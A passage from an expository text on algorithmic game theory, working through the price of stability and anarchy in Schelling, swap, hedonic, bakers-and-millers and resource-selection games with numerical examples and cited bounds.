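With $y=1000$ and $\alpha=31$, the optimum is at least 1,876 and any equilibrium is at most 1,517, so the price of stability is at least 1.23. With 100,000 agents of each colour and $\alpha=301$, it is at least 1.32. If $\alpha$ grows while $\alpha/y$ tends to 0, the price of stability tends to 4/3, because the better layout gives nearly everyone a utility close to 1, while in every equilibrium the agents in $J$, who are half of the total, get only about 1/2.

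The proof of the upper bound for one type does not carry over, because with two or more types improving jumps need not lead to an equilibrium. The only upper bound is again the price of anarchy. Suppose there are $k$ types of equal size, with at least two agents each, and an empty node has $x$ agents beside it. Adding up what every agent could get there shows that an equilibrium has welfare of at least

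$$\frac{x}{x+1}\cdot\frac{n-k}{k}.$$

The optimum is at most $n-k$, so the price of anarchy is at most $k(x+1)/x$. This bound is $2k$ if the empty node has a single neighbour and close to $k$ if it has many. For two equal types in general, the price of stability is therefore between 4/3 and 4. In the game with 31 connecting places, every empty node has at least 31 neighbouring agents, so the upper bound for that game is about 2.06.

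The price of anarchy is exactly 4, and an example with eight agents reaches it. A red agent occupies the centre of a tree and has four blue neighbours. One of these blues is also next to a second red agent, whose other neighbours are the last two reds. The three reds away from the centre get 1/2 each and everyone else gets 0, for a welfare of 3/2. The centre is also joined by one edge to each of two empty cliques of four nodes. The only empty nodes next to an agent are the two beside the centre, where a red agent would get at most 1/2 and a blue agent 0, so nobody gains by moving. If each colour filled its own clique, all eight agents would get 3/4, for a welfare of 6. That assignment is also stable, so the price of stability here is 1.

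### Lines and trees

Kanellopoulos and colleagues note that on a line, the optimal assignment is stable for any number of types. It places agents of the same type next to each other and separates the types with empty nodes where possible. With two types and one empty node between them, an agent at the far end of the red block has one friend and gets 1/2. If it moved to the empty node, it would have one red and one blue neighbour and get 1/3. With more empty nodes, a red agent could at best move next to one friend and nobody else, which again gives only 1/2.

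With one type, the optimum is stable on every tree. A tree has no cycles, so some agent has at most one neighbour. An optimal assignment leaves nobody isolated, since an isolated agent could join others without making anyone worse off. That agent therefore has exactly one neighbour, and the first step of the 3/2 proof applies. Agents on a tree can still end up in a poor equilibrium. If 100 agents sit in separated pairs on a line, welfare is 50, compared with 66.3 if they form a single block.

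A line limits the harm that one agent can do by leaving, because each agent has at most two neighbours. In the games with a gap, some places have far more neighbours than others. Each place in $I$ is next to 1,970 others, while each place in $J$ is next to 31. Such differences do not guarantee a gap. The centre of a star can have any number of neighbours, but a star is a tree, so with one type its optimum is stable. For a gap with one type, the agents in the optimal assignment must all have at least two neighbours, which requires a graph with cycles. With two types, a gap can occur even on a tree, and under the ordinary fraction ten agents are enough.

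## Agents who trade places instead of moving to empty ones

In a swap game every place is occupied, so an agent can move only by trading with another agent who also gains. Every assignment would be an equilibrium by the definition used for jump games, since no agent can move alone.

### A move that needs a partner

An assignment that one agent would like to leave can still be stable if no other agent will trade places with it. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (De la Haye et al., 2026) studies agents who form groups, such as runners who want to train with others of similar pace. In one example, seven agents with the values 1, 1, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 8 form two groups. Each agent's cost is the average difference between its value and those of the others in its group. The division with the lowest total cost, 28/3 or about 9.33, puts the three 1s in one group and the other four agents in the second.

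The agent with value 4 has a cost of 10/3, which would drop to 3 in the other group. If it can move without trading places, it does, and the total cost rises to 10. This division is stable and all the remaining divisions have higher total costs, so the price of stability is 15/14. If agents can only trade places, the agent with value 4 must trade with one of the three agents with value 1, whose cost would rise from 0 to 19/3. None of them would agree, so the division with the lowest total cost is stable and the price of stability is 1.

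Neither kind of stability implies the other. Suppose four agents with values 0, 0, 10 and 10 form two mixed pairs, and each agent's cost is its largest difference from anyone in its group. Nobody gains by joining the other pair, because it also contains someone 10 away. But if the 0 from one pair trades places with the 10 from the other, everyone's cost falls to 0.

Because an agent needs a willing partner to trade places, very bad assignments can also be stable. *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs* (Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two agents of each of three types, who all want neighbours of their own type. A red, a blue and a green agent occupy a ring of three places. Each ring place also has a leaf, with a blue agent beside the red one, a green beside the blue and a red beside the green. No agent has a neighbour of its own type, so everyone gets 0.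 The red agent on the ring could reach the other red by taking the green agent's ring place, but the green agent would still have no green neighbour after the trade. All other trades fail in the same way. If each type had one ring place and its leaf, welfare would be 4, and that assignment is stable too. The price of anarchy is therefore infinite, while the price of stability is 1.

### Two types and a gap of 4/3

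With only two types, if one agent would gain from a trade, the other usually would too. Suppose utility is the fraction of neighbours of one's own type, and a red and a blue agent who are not neighbours have utilities $u_r$ and $u_b$. The share of red agents around the blue agent is $1-u_b$, so the red agent would gain $1-u_b-u_r$ by trading, and the blue agent would gain the same amount. In *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games*, Bilò, Bilò and colleagues (2020) show that an assignment is stable if and only if the utilities of every red-blue pair add up to at least 1, or to at least $1-1/d$ if the two are neighbours, where $d$ is the number of neighbours of whichever agent has fewer.

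Agarwal and colleagues use a tree to show that the price of stability for two types can be at least 4/3. Its root has $2x-1$ leaves and two branch nodes, each with $x$ leaves. There are $2x+1$ agents of each type. The table shows the case $x=10$, with 42 places.

| Places | Number | Better assignment | Stable assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | red, 0.90 | red, 0.48 |
| Leaves of the root | 19 | red, 1 | 9 red, 1; 10 blue, 0 |
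| First branch node | 1 | blue, 0.82 | red, 1 |
| Its leaves | 10 | 9 blue, 1; 1 red, 0 | red, 1 |
| Second branch node | 1 | blue, 0.91 | blue, 0.91 |
| Its leaves | 10 | blue, 1 | blue, 1 |
| Welfare | | 40.63 | 31.39 |

In the better assignment, one red agent has only blue neighbours, so its utility is 0. It trades places with the blue agent at the second branch node, and each gains 1/11. The ten blue agents on that node's leaves now have a red agent as their only neighbour, so each loses 1. Welfare falls to 30.95.

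One of these ten then trades with the red agent at the root. Both gain 1/21, but the 19 red agents on the root's leaves all drop from 1 to 0, and welfare falls to 12.14. The remaining nine blue agents below the red branch node trade with nine of those reds, and all 18 agents go from 0 to 1. This leads to the stable assignment in the table, with the two colours exchanged.

No other assignment is stable. Suppose the root is red. If some leaf of the root is blue, the agent there gets 0 and would trade with any red agent in a branch who has a blue neighbour in that branch. So each branch must have a single colour. Neither colour has enough agents to fill both branches, so one branch is red and the other blue, as in the table. If all the root's leaves are red, only one red agent is left for the branches. If that agent is on a leaf, it makes the first trade described above. If it is at a branch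 node, the agent at the root makes the second trade.

The stable assignment has welfare at most $3x+2$, and the better one has at least $4x-1$. The ratio of the better welfare to the stable one is therefore at least $(4x-1)/(3x+2)$, which tends to $4/3$ as $x$ grows.

For an upper bound, let each colour have $y \geq 2$ agents and add up the test of Bilò and colleagues over all $y^2$ red-blue pairs. Each agent's utility appears in $y$ pairs. If every deduction $1/d$ is counted against the agent with $d$ neighbours, the deductions for neighbouring pairs total at most 1 per agent. A stable assignment therefore has welfare of at least $y-2$, compared with a maximum of $2y$. The more exact bound on the price of anarchy from Bilò and colleagues is $2+4/n$ for $n$ agents in two equal types. In large games of this kind, the worst price of stability is therefore between 4/3 and 2.

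These bounds apply only where a stable assignment exists. Elkind and colleagues give a tree that has no stable assignment when agents can jump to empty places. Agarwal and colleagues remove the tree's end node and show that, when five red and five blue agents fill the ten remaining places, there is no stable assignment for trades either. Bilò and colleagues show that every tree has a stable assignment if only neighbours may trade.

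### Why the optimum is stable on regular graphs

On the 42-place tree, a link between the second branch node and one of its leaves is worth 1 to the agent on the leaf but only 1/11 to the agent at the node. This is why the agents who make the first trade gain so little from it while the other agents lose so much.

In a regular graph, every place has the same number of neighbours, $\delta$. A link between two agents of the same type is then worth $1/\delta$ to both of them, so whatever the traders gain from their new links, their neighbours gain too. The externality of a trade equals the traders' combined gain, and

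$$SW(v') - SW(v) = 2\,\big[\text{gain of } i + \text{gain of } j\big].$$

Social welfare therefore rises with every trade that both partners want. This makes it a potential function, so every optimal assignment is stable. Agarwal and colleagues use this argument to prove that the price of stability is 1 on regular graphs for any number of types.

The argument needs only that the two ends of every edge have the same number of neighbours. A connected graph that meets this condition is regular. The separate groups that de la Haye and colleagues study also meet it, even if their sizes differ, because all members of a group have the same number of companions. The price of stability for trades is therefore 1 if the cost is the average difference, or the share of companions who are further away than some cutoff. De la Haye and colleagues prove the same for the largest difference, with a longer argument.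 If agents can join groups without trading places, the price of stability can exceed 1 for all three costs.

### Types as points on a scale

*Schelling Games with Continuous Types* applies these three costs to neighbours on a connected graph. Types are numbers between 0 and 1, such as incomes, ages or political positions. The paper gives these bounds on the price of stability for trades:

| Cost to an agent | Path | Regular graph | Any connected graph |
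|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference from a neighbour | at most 2 | none given | of order $n$ |
| Average difference | 1 | 1 | none given |
| Share of neighbours beyond the cutoff | at most 2 | 1 | none given |

On a path, placing the agents in order of type gives a stable assignment for all three costs. With the largest difference as the cost, the total cost of this assignment is at most twice the distance between the lowest and highest types. The total cost of any order is at least that distance, which gives the bound of 2. The paper conjectures that some optimal order on a path is always stable, which would lower the bounds of 2 to 1.

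For the gap of order $n$, the paper uses four cliques of slightly different sizes, and each type has exactly enough agents to fill one of them. One linking place in each clique connects the cliques in a chain. Only the four agents on these linking places have a neighbour of another type. The table shows an example with 410 agents and the welfare lost from the largest difference.

| Clique | Agents | Type | Cost of the linking agent |
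|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 102 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 103 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 104 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The linking agents of cliques 1 and 4 both gain by trading places. The first lowers its cost from 0.50 to 0.49, because its most distant neighbour is now the agent of type 0.01 instead of the one of type 1. The second lowers its cost from 0.66 to 0.33. But the trade raises the total cost from 3.14 to 36.6, because each of the 203 agents left behind in the two cliques has a new neighbour who differs from it by 1/6.

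Any other assignment must also mix types in at least one clique, and every agent in that clique has a cost of at least 1/6. With at least 101 agents in each clique, every stable assignment has a total cost of at least 16.8, so the price of stability is more than 5. With about ten times as many agents, it is more than 50. The price of stability grows at most linearly in $n$, because the agents' costs along any path from the lowest type to the highest add up to at least the difference between those types, and no agent's cost exceeds that difference.

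This game still has a potential function. In a list of all the costs from highest to lowest, each trade lowers the first entry that changes. The highest costs take priority, so a trade that lowers a cost of 0.66 counts as an improvement even if the costs of 203 agents rise from 0 to 1/6.

The tree with 42 places gives a lower bound for the two empty cells in the last column, although neither paper makes this connection. If red is type 0 and blue is type 1, an agent's average difference from its neighbours is the share of them that are unlike it, or 1 minus the utility used before. These differences add up to 1.37 in the better assignment and 10.61 in the stable one, a ratio of 7.8. With 402 places the ratio is 97, and it grows like $n/4$. The same holds for any cutoff below 1. The ratio of total utilities for the same trees never exceeds 4/3, because the loss is measured against a large total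 welfare instead of a very small total difference.

### How many agents have an unlike neighbour

Like Elkind and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues count the agents with at least one neighbour of another type, and call this number the degree of integration. Even the best stable assignment can be very poor by this measure.

One of their examples is a tree with 11 red and 10 blue agents, in which the root has two branch nodes with nine leaves each. All 21 agents have an unlike neighbour if the root is red, one branch node is red with blue leaves, and the other is blue with red leaves. This assignment is not stable, because every agent on a leaf gets 0, and a blue one and a red one can trade places so that both get 1. In the only stable assignment, apart from mirror images, the root, one branch node and its leaves are red, and the other branch node and its leaves are blue. Only the agents at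 the root and the blue branch node then have an unlike neighbour, so the price of stability for integration is 21/2. On trees of this form with $n$ agents, it is $n/2$. This is the highest possible value for two types, because on a connected graph at least one agent of each type has an unlike neighbour.

The same assignment has the highest possible welfare. Some edge must join the two colours, and the edge between the root and a branch node lowers welfare least, by 1/2 + 1/10. Welfare is 20.4, and the price of stability for welfare is 1.

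Long lines allow much more integration. If each type has at least two agents, Agarwal and colleagues place them in blocks of two or three of the same type. Every agent then has a neighbour of its own type, and no two agents can both gain by trading places. By alternating the types of the blocks as far as possible, they prove that the price of stability for integration on a line is at most 9/4, and about 3/2 if all types are large.

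Six red and three blue agents reach the bound of 9/4. If they stand in the order red, blue, red, repeated three times, all nine have an unlike neighbour. This order is not stable, because a blue agent with only red neighbours would trade with a red agent who stands next to another blue. The three blues therefore end up together, and at most four agents, two blue and two red, have an unlike neighbour.

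### Trades between agents who want diversity

Li and colleagues reverse the preferences and study three utilities. An agent may want at least one unlike neighbour, as many unlike neighbours as possible, or as many other types among its neighbours as possible. Under all three, every trade reduces the number of edges between agents of the same type by at least 2, so the agents reach a stable assignment after at most half as many trades as there are edges. The variety-seeking jump game has no such guarantee.

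For agents who count types, the proof compares the types of neighbours that the two trading agents have. Suppose a red agent has neighbours of $a$ types other than red and blue, and a blue agent has neighbours of $b$ such types. If the two agents are not neighbours, the red agent can gain from a trade only if $b \geq a$, and the blue agent only if $a \geq b$, so both can gain only if $a = b$. The red agent then gains only if it has no blue neighbour now and would have one after the trade. Likewise, the blue agent gains only if it has no red neighbour now and would have one after the trade. Each agent therefore moves from a place with at least one neighbour of its own type to a place with none, so the trade removes at least one edge between red agents and one between blue agents. If the two agents are neighbours, they can't both gain.

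The price of stability is therefore 1 on every graph for two of the utilities. If agents count their unlike neighbours, welfare is twice the number of mixed edges, so it rises with every trade. If agents need only one unlike neighbour, two agents trade only when both are surrounded by their own type, so the trade can only benefit their old neighbours.

Li and colleagues state in a footnote that the optimal assignment is also stable for the third utility. A new example with two red, two blue and 100 green agents shows that this is not true if the types can differ in size. The two red agents occupy one pair of adjacent hubs, and the two blue agents occupy another. Each green agent is next to one hub from each pair, with 25 green agents for each of the four combinations. Every green agent gets 2 and every hub agent gets 1, so the welfare is 204, the maximum.

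A red and a blue hub agent can trade places, and each then gets 2. The other two hub agents also gain 1 each, but half of the green agents now have two hub neighbours of the same colour and lose 1 each. Welfare falls to 158, and the new assignment is stable. Every assignment with a welfare of 204 allows such a trade, and no other assignment has more than 159, so the price of stability is at least 1.28. It tends to 4/3 as the number of green agents grows.

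The example doesn't settle the case that Li and colleagues mainly study, in which all $k$ types have nearly the same size, but there the price of anarchy limits the gap. Two agents of different types would trade places if each had only neighbours of its own type. In a stable assignment, at most one type can therefore have such agents, and every agent of the other $k-1$ types has a neighbour of another type. At least about $(k-1)/k$ of all agents have such a neighbour, so the price of anarchy for integration is at most about $k/(k-1)$ under any of the three utilities. If agents count types, the same argument guarantees those agents a utility of only 1 out of a possible $k-1$, so the upper bound for welfare is $k$.

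In simulations on a grid that wraps around, Li and colleagues found that trades removed segregation even when agents started out segregated. Agents who counted unlike neighbours produced more integration and more mixed edges, while agents who counted the types among their neighbours ended up with more types around them.

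## Bakers and millers choosing where to work

On a graph, each agent has its own set of neighbours. If any number of agents can share a location instead, all agents there have the same neighbours, and welfare can be calculated by simple counting. *Fractional Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandl and colleagues, 2017) describes a game of this kind, in which bakers and millers choose where to set up their businesses. Millers sell to bakers, so each business wants many of the other type at its location and few competitors of its own type.

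Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik (2025), in *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations*, define an agent's utility as the number of agents of the other type at its location, divided by the number of its own type, itself included. At a location with $B$ bakers and $M$ millers,

$$u_{\text{baker}} = \frac{M}{B}, \qquad u_{\text{miller}} = \frac{B}{M}.$$

If three millers share twelve bakers, each miller gets 4 and each baker gets 1/4. The same model could describe workers and companies choosing cities, or sellers and customers choosing between online marketplaces.

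### Welfare as a headcount

The $B$ bakers at a mixed location get $M/B$ each, or $M$ in total, and the $M$ millers get $B$ in total. The location's welfare is therefore $B+M$, the number of agents there. A location with only one type has welfare 0. Total welfare is thus the number of agents who share a location with at least one agent of the other type. This number is also a measure of integration, which on graphs could differ greatly from welfare.

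With more than two types, a location where $q$ types are present is worth $q-1$ times its headcount, by the same sum.

If everyone may go anywhere, gathering all $n$ agents in one place achieves the maximum welfare for two types, which is $n$. No agent wants to leave alone, because it would get 0 at another location. Aziz and colleagues prove the stronger result that no group can leave together and make one member better off without making another worse off. The group's millers lose if it has more millers per baker than the whole population, and its bakers lose if it has fewer.

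Every equilibrium is also optimal, as long as there is at least one agent of each type. A baker without a miller gets 0 and would gain by moving to any location that has one, and likewise for a miller without a baker. Every equilibrium therefore has only mixed locations and has welfare $n$, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1.

### Two millers and 31 bakers who cannot move

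Krogmann and colleagues let millers choose any location but limit each baker to its own list, just as many customers can only use nearby shops. This restriction is enough to make the best assignment unstable. The following example is new but follows one of their constructions.

Ten bakers can work only at A and 21 only at B. Two millers can choose either place.

| Millers | Utility of the millers | Welfare | Next move |
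|---|---|---|---|
| both at A | 5 each | 12 | either miller to B |
| one at A, one at B | 10 and 21 | 33 | the miller at A to B |
| both at B | 10.5 each | 23 | none |

With one miller at each place, all 33 agents are in mixed company, so no assignment can do better. But if the miller at A moved to B, its share of bakers would rise from 10 to 10.5, half of the 21 at B. The only equilibrium has both millers at B, which gives a welfare of 23. The price of stability is therefore 33/23, or about 1.43. A payment of 0.5 to the miller at A would keep it there.

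The mover gains 0.5, and the externality is −10.5. The total utility of the millers at a location always equals the number of bakers there, so a second miller adds nothing to it. Everything the mover gets at B therefore comes from the other miller, whose utility falls from 21 to 10.5. The bakers at B gain a total of 1 because they now have two millers to buy from, and the bakers at A lose the same amount.

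The bakers resemble the stubborn agents in the games of Elkind and colleagues, except that their utility counts towards welfare. Giving one baker a choice can close the gap. Suppose one of the 21 bakers at B could also work at A. If it does, A has 11 bakers and B has 20. The miller at A gets 11 and would get only 10 at B, so it stays. The baker gets 1/11 at A and would get 1/21 at B, so it stays too, and welfare is 33. The assignment with both millers at B is still an equilibrium, so the agents may end up in either. Krogmann and colleagues show the same two possibilities in an example with two millers and four bakers, one of them flexible, where one equilibrium has welfare 6 and another has welfare 5.

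### Larger hubs

More millers make the gap wider. Suppose there are $m$ millers, a hub with $am+1$ bakers and $m-1$ side locations with $a$ bakers each, and no baker can move. One miller at each location puts everyone in mixed company. A miller at a side location gets at most $a$, but at the hub it would get at least

$$\frac{am+1}{m} = a + \frac{1}{m},$$

even if all the other millers were already there. Every miller therefore ends up at the hub, and the price of stability is

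$$\frac{(2m-1)a+m+1}{ma+m+1},$$

which tends to $2-1/m$ as $a$ grows.

| Millers | $a=10$ | $a=100$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.98 | 1.99 |

Each departure from a side location lowers welfare by $a$. With ten millers and $a=10$, the first miller to leave raises its utility from 10 to 50.5, because it shares the hub with only one other miller. The last to leave gains only 0.1 and also leaves ten bakers with nobody to buy from.

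### The bounds of Krogmann and colleagues

Krogmann and colleagues measure efficiency by coverage, the number of bakers with a miller at their location, instead of by the sum of utilities. In the game with 31 bakers, coverage is 31 at best and 21 in the equilibrium, a ratio of 1.48. They prove that with $L$ locations and $m$ millers, the price of stability for coverage is exactly

$$1+\frac{\min(L,m)-1}{m}.$$

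With at least as many locations as millers, this is $2-1/m$, the limit of the hub construction. It is always below 2.

The proof of the upper bound constructs an equilibrium in which the millers use only the $\min(L,m)$ locations that together could serve the most bakers. Let $u$ be the lowest utility of any miller in this equilibrium. The millers' utilities add up to the coverage, so coverage is at least $mu$. Any of the chosen locations without a miller can have at most $u$ bakers, because otherwise the worst-off miller would move there. At most $\min(L,m)-1$ of the chosen locations have no miller, so the equilibrium misses at most $(\min(L,m)-1)u$ bakers. In the game with A and B, $u$ is 10.5, coverage is 21 and the equilibrium misses ten bakers.

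The same formula holds for the sum of utilities, which Krogmann and colleagues do not treat separately. In an equilibrium, every miller has a baker, so welfare is coverage plus $m$. The optimum is at most the best coverage plus $m$. Adding $m$ to the numerator and denominator of a ratio above 1 lowers the ratio, so the upper bound still holds, and the ratio in the hub construction approaches it.

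A stable assignment can be far worse than the best one. In an example with one miller and 100 bakers, each baker can choose a common location or a private one. If every baker is at a private location and the miller is with one of them, nobody can gain by moving alone. Coverage is then 1, compared with 100 if everyone meets at the common location. Krogmann and colleagues show that the price of anarchy for coverage is always the number of bakers. For the sum of utilities, the ratio in this example is 101/2, because the miller's utility also counts in both assignments. Meeting at the common location is also stable, so the price of stability here is 1.

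Finding the best assignment is NP-hard, and so is finding the best equilibrium. But Krogmann and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds an equilibrium with at least 31% of the best possible coverage. The algorithm first puts the bakers in as few locations as it can, then adds the millers one at a time wherever each does best, and finally spreads the bakers out until none wants to move.

The size of the gap also depends on how utility is measured. In the original version of Aziz and colleagues, an agent's utility is the share of its group that belongs to the other type, which equals $u/(1+u)$. This share rises with $u$, so agents rank locations the same way and the equilibria are the same. But the shares add up to 3.73 with one miller each at A and B, and to 3.65 with both millers at B, so the price of stability is only 1.02 instead of 1.43. An increase from 10 to 21 bakers more than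 doubles a lone miller's ratio but raises its share only from 0.91 to 0.95.

### A potential function based on entropy

The algorithm of Krogmann and colleagues depends on the millers being free to go anywhere. They left open whether the game has a potential function. Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026), in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games*, found one that also works when both bakers and millers face restrictions. For two types it is

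$$\Phi = \sum_{\ell} \log \frac{(B_\ell+M_\ell)!}{B_\ell!\,M_\ell!},$$

where the sum runs over all locations $\ell$. The fraction is the number of ways to line up the agents at a location if one can tell a baker from a miller but not one baker from another. A location with ten bakers and no miller allows one line-up, and adding a miller makes it 11, since the miller can stand in any of 11 positions. For large groups, the logarithm is close to the headcount multiplied by the entropy of the mix, a standard measure of how evenly the types are balanced.

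To see why $\Phi$ rises with every improving move, suppose a miller leaves a location with $B$ bakers and $M$ millers for one with $B'$ and $M'$. Its departure multiplies the number of line-ups at the old location by $M/(B+M)$, which is $1/(1+u)$, where $u$ is its old utility. Its arrival multiplies the number at the new location by $(B'+M'+1)/(M'+1)$, which is $1+u'$, where $u'$ is its new utility. The change in the potential is therefore

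$$\Phi(v')-\Phi(v) = \log\frac{1+u'}{1+u},$$

which is positive exactly when the miller gains. The same calculation works for bakers.

In the game with 31 bakers, the potential ranks the three assignments differently from welfare:

| Millers | Welfare | Line-ups at A × line-ups at B | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| both at A | 12 | 66 × 1 | log 66 |
| one at A, one at B | 33 | 11 × 22 | log 242 |
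| both at B | 23 | 1 × 253 | log 253 |

The miller's move from A to B multiplies the number of line-ups by 11.5/11, from 242 to 253. This factor depends only on the moving miller's utility, so the potential rises even though the other miller loses half of its utility. The assignment with the highest potential is the equilibrium with welfare 23.

The potential is also a poor guide to welfare in general. A group of 1 miller and 21 bakers and a group of 11 millers and 11 bakers both have a welfare of 22, but the first allows 22 line-ups and the second 705,432. For $n \geq 4$ agents of two types, the potential-function method that gave the $H_k$ bound for shared network costs yields a weak upper bound of $n/\log_2 n$ on the price of stability, which is 6.5 for the 33 agents here. This bound is a new calculation, since Alimi and colleagues give no bounds on welfare. Unlike the bound of Krogmann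 and colleagues, it covers the case where both types face restrictions.

Alimi and colleagues prove their result for any number of types and call the general class type-composition games. Each agent's utility depends on the ratio of the number of agents at its location to the number of its own type there, and agents may prefer this ratio to be high or low. The potential is at most $n \log q$ for $q$ types, and each improving move changes it by at least order $1/n^2$. The agents therefore reach an equilibrium after at most order $n^3 \log q$ moves.

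This guarantee holds only if all agents of a type count equally. Krogmann and colleagues show that if some bakers count for more than others, for instance because they buy more flour, a sequence of improving moves can lead back to where it started, even when everyone may go anywhere.

### Agents who ignore their own arrival

For agents who want to be with their own type, welfare itself can be the potential function if they ignore how their own arrival changes a location. Gadea Harder, Krogmann and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Resource Selection with Homophilic Agents*, study red and blue agents who choose between shared resources, such as families choosing schools or sports fans choosing pubs. Each agent can use only some of the resources. An agent's utility is the share of users at its chosen resource who have its colour, itself included. Shares above a threshold $\tau$ add no further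 utility, so $\tau=1$ means there is no limit.

Gadea Harder and colleagues call agents impact-blind if they compare their present utility with the share at another resource as it stands before they join. A family might know that a school is 25% red but not how many pupils it has, so it could not work out the share after its own child joined. Impact-aware agents, like those in all the earlier games, know the numbers and compare their present utility with the share they would get after joining.

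Suppose $\tau=1$ and a red agent leaves a resource with $n_1$ users, $b_1$ of them blue, for one with $n_2$ users, $b_2$ of them blue. Welfare changes by

$$2\left[\frac{b_1^2}{n_1(n_1-1)}-\frac{b_2^2}{n_2(n_2+1)}\right].$$

The first fraction is larger than the square of the blue share at the old resource, and the second is no larger than the square of the blue share at the new one. An impact-blind red agent moves only if the blue share is lower at the new resource, so its move always raises welfare. If the new resource is empty, there is no second fraction, and welfare still rises. An optimal assignment is therefore stable for impact-blind agents, and the price of stability is 1.

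Blindness would not help the millers. A miller makes a location less attractive to itself by arriving, so a blind miller overestimates its gain from moving. The miller at A would expect the 21 that the miller at B gets now, instead of the 10.5 it would get after moving, and would be even more eager to leave. Blind agents move less often when they want to be with their own type, because their arrival makes a location more attractive to them and they underestimate the gain.

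### When agents count themselves

For impact-aware agents, the price of stability can exceed 1 even with $\tau=1$. In a new example, one school has four red and five blue pupils and another has a single blue pupil. Only one of the red pupils can choose between the schools. It gets 4/9 at its current school and would get 1/2 at the other, so it moves. An impact-blind pupil would stay, because the other school has no reds. The move lowers welfare from 5.56 to 5.25, mainly because the blue pupil at the second school drops from 1 to 1/2. These are the only two possible assignments and only the second is stable, so the price of stability is 200/189, or about 1.06.

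Gadea Harder and colleagues also give an example of a move that lowers welfare, but their numbers contain a small error. A red agent leaves a resource with 19 reds, including itself, and 81 blues for a resource with one red and nine blues. Its share of reds would fall from 0.19 to 2/11, or about 0.182, so it would not want to move. The example works with 18 reds and 82 blues at the first resource, and welfare then falls by 0.11.

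An impact-aware agent can at most double its utility by leaving the optimum. Gadea Harder and colleagues prove this bound for any assignment where no single move can raise welfare at $\tau=1$. In the hub game with ten millers, by contrast, a miller can multiply its utility by five.

Gadea Harder and colleagues proved that impact-aware agents always reach an equilibrium if $\tau \leq 1/2$, and conjectured the same for higher thresholds. Alimi and colleagues confirmed this with the entropy potential, which falls with every improving move here instead of rising. In the example with ten pupils, the number of line-ups falls from 126 to 112. But an equilibrium may not exist if agents want a particular mix. In Zeiler's *Stability in Single-Peaked Strategic Resource Selection Games* (2025), all agents have the same ideal share of their own colour, strictly between 0 and 1. If the graph of who can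 use which resource is a binary tree, impact-aware agents always reach an equilibrium when the ideal share is at most 1/2. For every higher ideal share, some game of this kind has no equilibrium. Impact-blind agents are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium on such trees only if the ideal share is at least 3/5.

The price of anarchy is the same for both kinds of agents. With $\tau=1$ it is 2, because the average utility at any resource is at least 1/2. If one pairs red users with blue ones, the two shares in each pair add up to 1, and any users left over belong to the majority and get at least 1/2. Even an unstable assignment therefore has at least half the highest possible welfare. For lower thresholds, Gadea Harder and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is $2\tau$ if $\tau$ is at least $2-\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59, and $4/(4-\tau)$ otherwise.

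| Threshold $\tau$ | Price of anarchy | Price of stability, impact-blind agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.14 | above 1, at most 1.14 |
| 0.71 | 1.41 | at most 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | at most 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last column combines the price of anarchy with a second upper bound, $1/\tau$. The second bound holds because the assignment that is optimal at $\tau=1$ is stable for impact-blind agents at every threshold, and lowering the threshold from 1 to $\tau$ reduces each agent's utility in that assignment to no less than $\tau$ times its original value. The two bounds cross at $\tau = 1/\sqrt{2}$, so the price of stability for impact-blind agents never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$. For impact-aware agents, the only upper bound is the price of anarchy, so their price of stability at $\tau=1$ is known only to lie between 1.06 and 2.

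A threshold can create a gap for both kinds of agents because it stops the majority from benefiting when a member of the minority leaves. Take $\tau=1/2$, with five blue and seven red agents at one resource and one blue agent at another. One of the five blues can raise its utility from 5/12 to 1/2 by joining the lone blue agent. The four blues it leaves behind drop from 5/12 to 4/11 each, a total loss of 0.21. The reds gain nothing from their larger majority because they already had the maximum utility of 1/2. Welfare falls from 6.08 to 5.95. Without the threshold, the seven reds would gain 0.37 between them, more than the four blues lose.

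## Payments that hold agents at the optimal assignment

A planner who can't order agents to stay in place can still advise them or pay them. Advice is enough if the optimal assignment is stable but the agents have ended up in a worse one. If the optimal assignment is unstable, some agent gains by ignoring the advice and needs another reason to stay, such as a payment.

### What private recommendations add

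Advice can lead to a better outcome than the best equilibrium if each agent hears only its own part. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *On the Value of Correlation*, illustrate this with a game adapted from one by Robert Aumann. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second player: left | Second player: right |
|---|---|---|
| First player: top | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
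| First player: bottom | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

The best equilibria are top-left and bottom-right, each with a total of 6. Bottom-left has a total of 8, but both players would gain 1 by leaving it.

Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells other than top-right, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only its own move. If the first player hears "top", it knows that the second has heard "left", so obeying gives it 5 instead of 4. If it hears "bottom", the second player is equally likely to have heard "left" or "right", and the first player gets 2.5 on average from either move. The same holds for the second player, so neither gains by disobeying. Such a scheme is called a correlated equilibrium, and here the two players' payoffs add up to 20/3, or about 6.67, on average.

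Ashlagi and colleagues split the loss into two ratios. The mediation value, 10/9 in this game, is the welfare of the best correlated equilibrium divided by that of the best ordinary equilibrium, in which players may also randomise independently. The enforcement value, 6/5 in this game, is the optimal welfare divided by that of the best correlated equilibrium. In games with two players and two moves each, the mediation value is at most 4/3, but it has no upper limit with a third player or a third move. The enforcement value has no upper limit even in the smallest games, because a player may have a move that is better for them whatever the other does.

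Two of the earlier games are of that kind. With 31 bakers, each miller does better at B than at A wherever the other miller goes, so no recommendation will persuade a miller to go to A. In the game with three players and a link that costs 1.01, player 3's private path is always cheaper than sharing the link, so player 3 leaves the link and the other two then leave as well.

### The price of a chosen outcome

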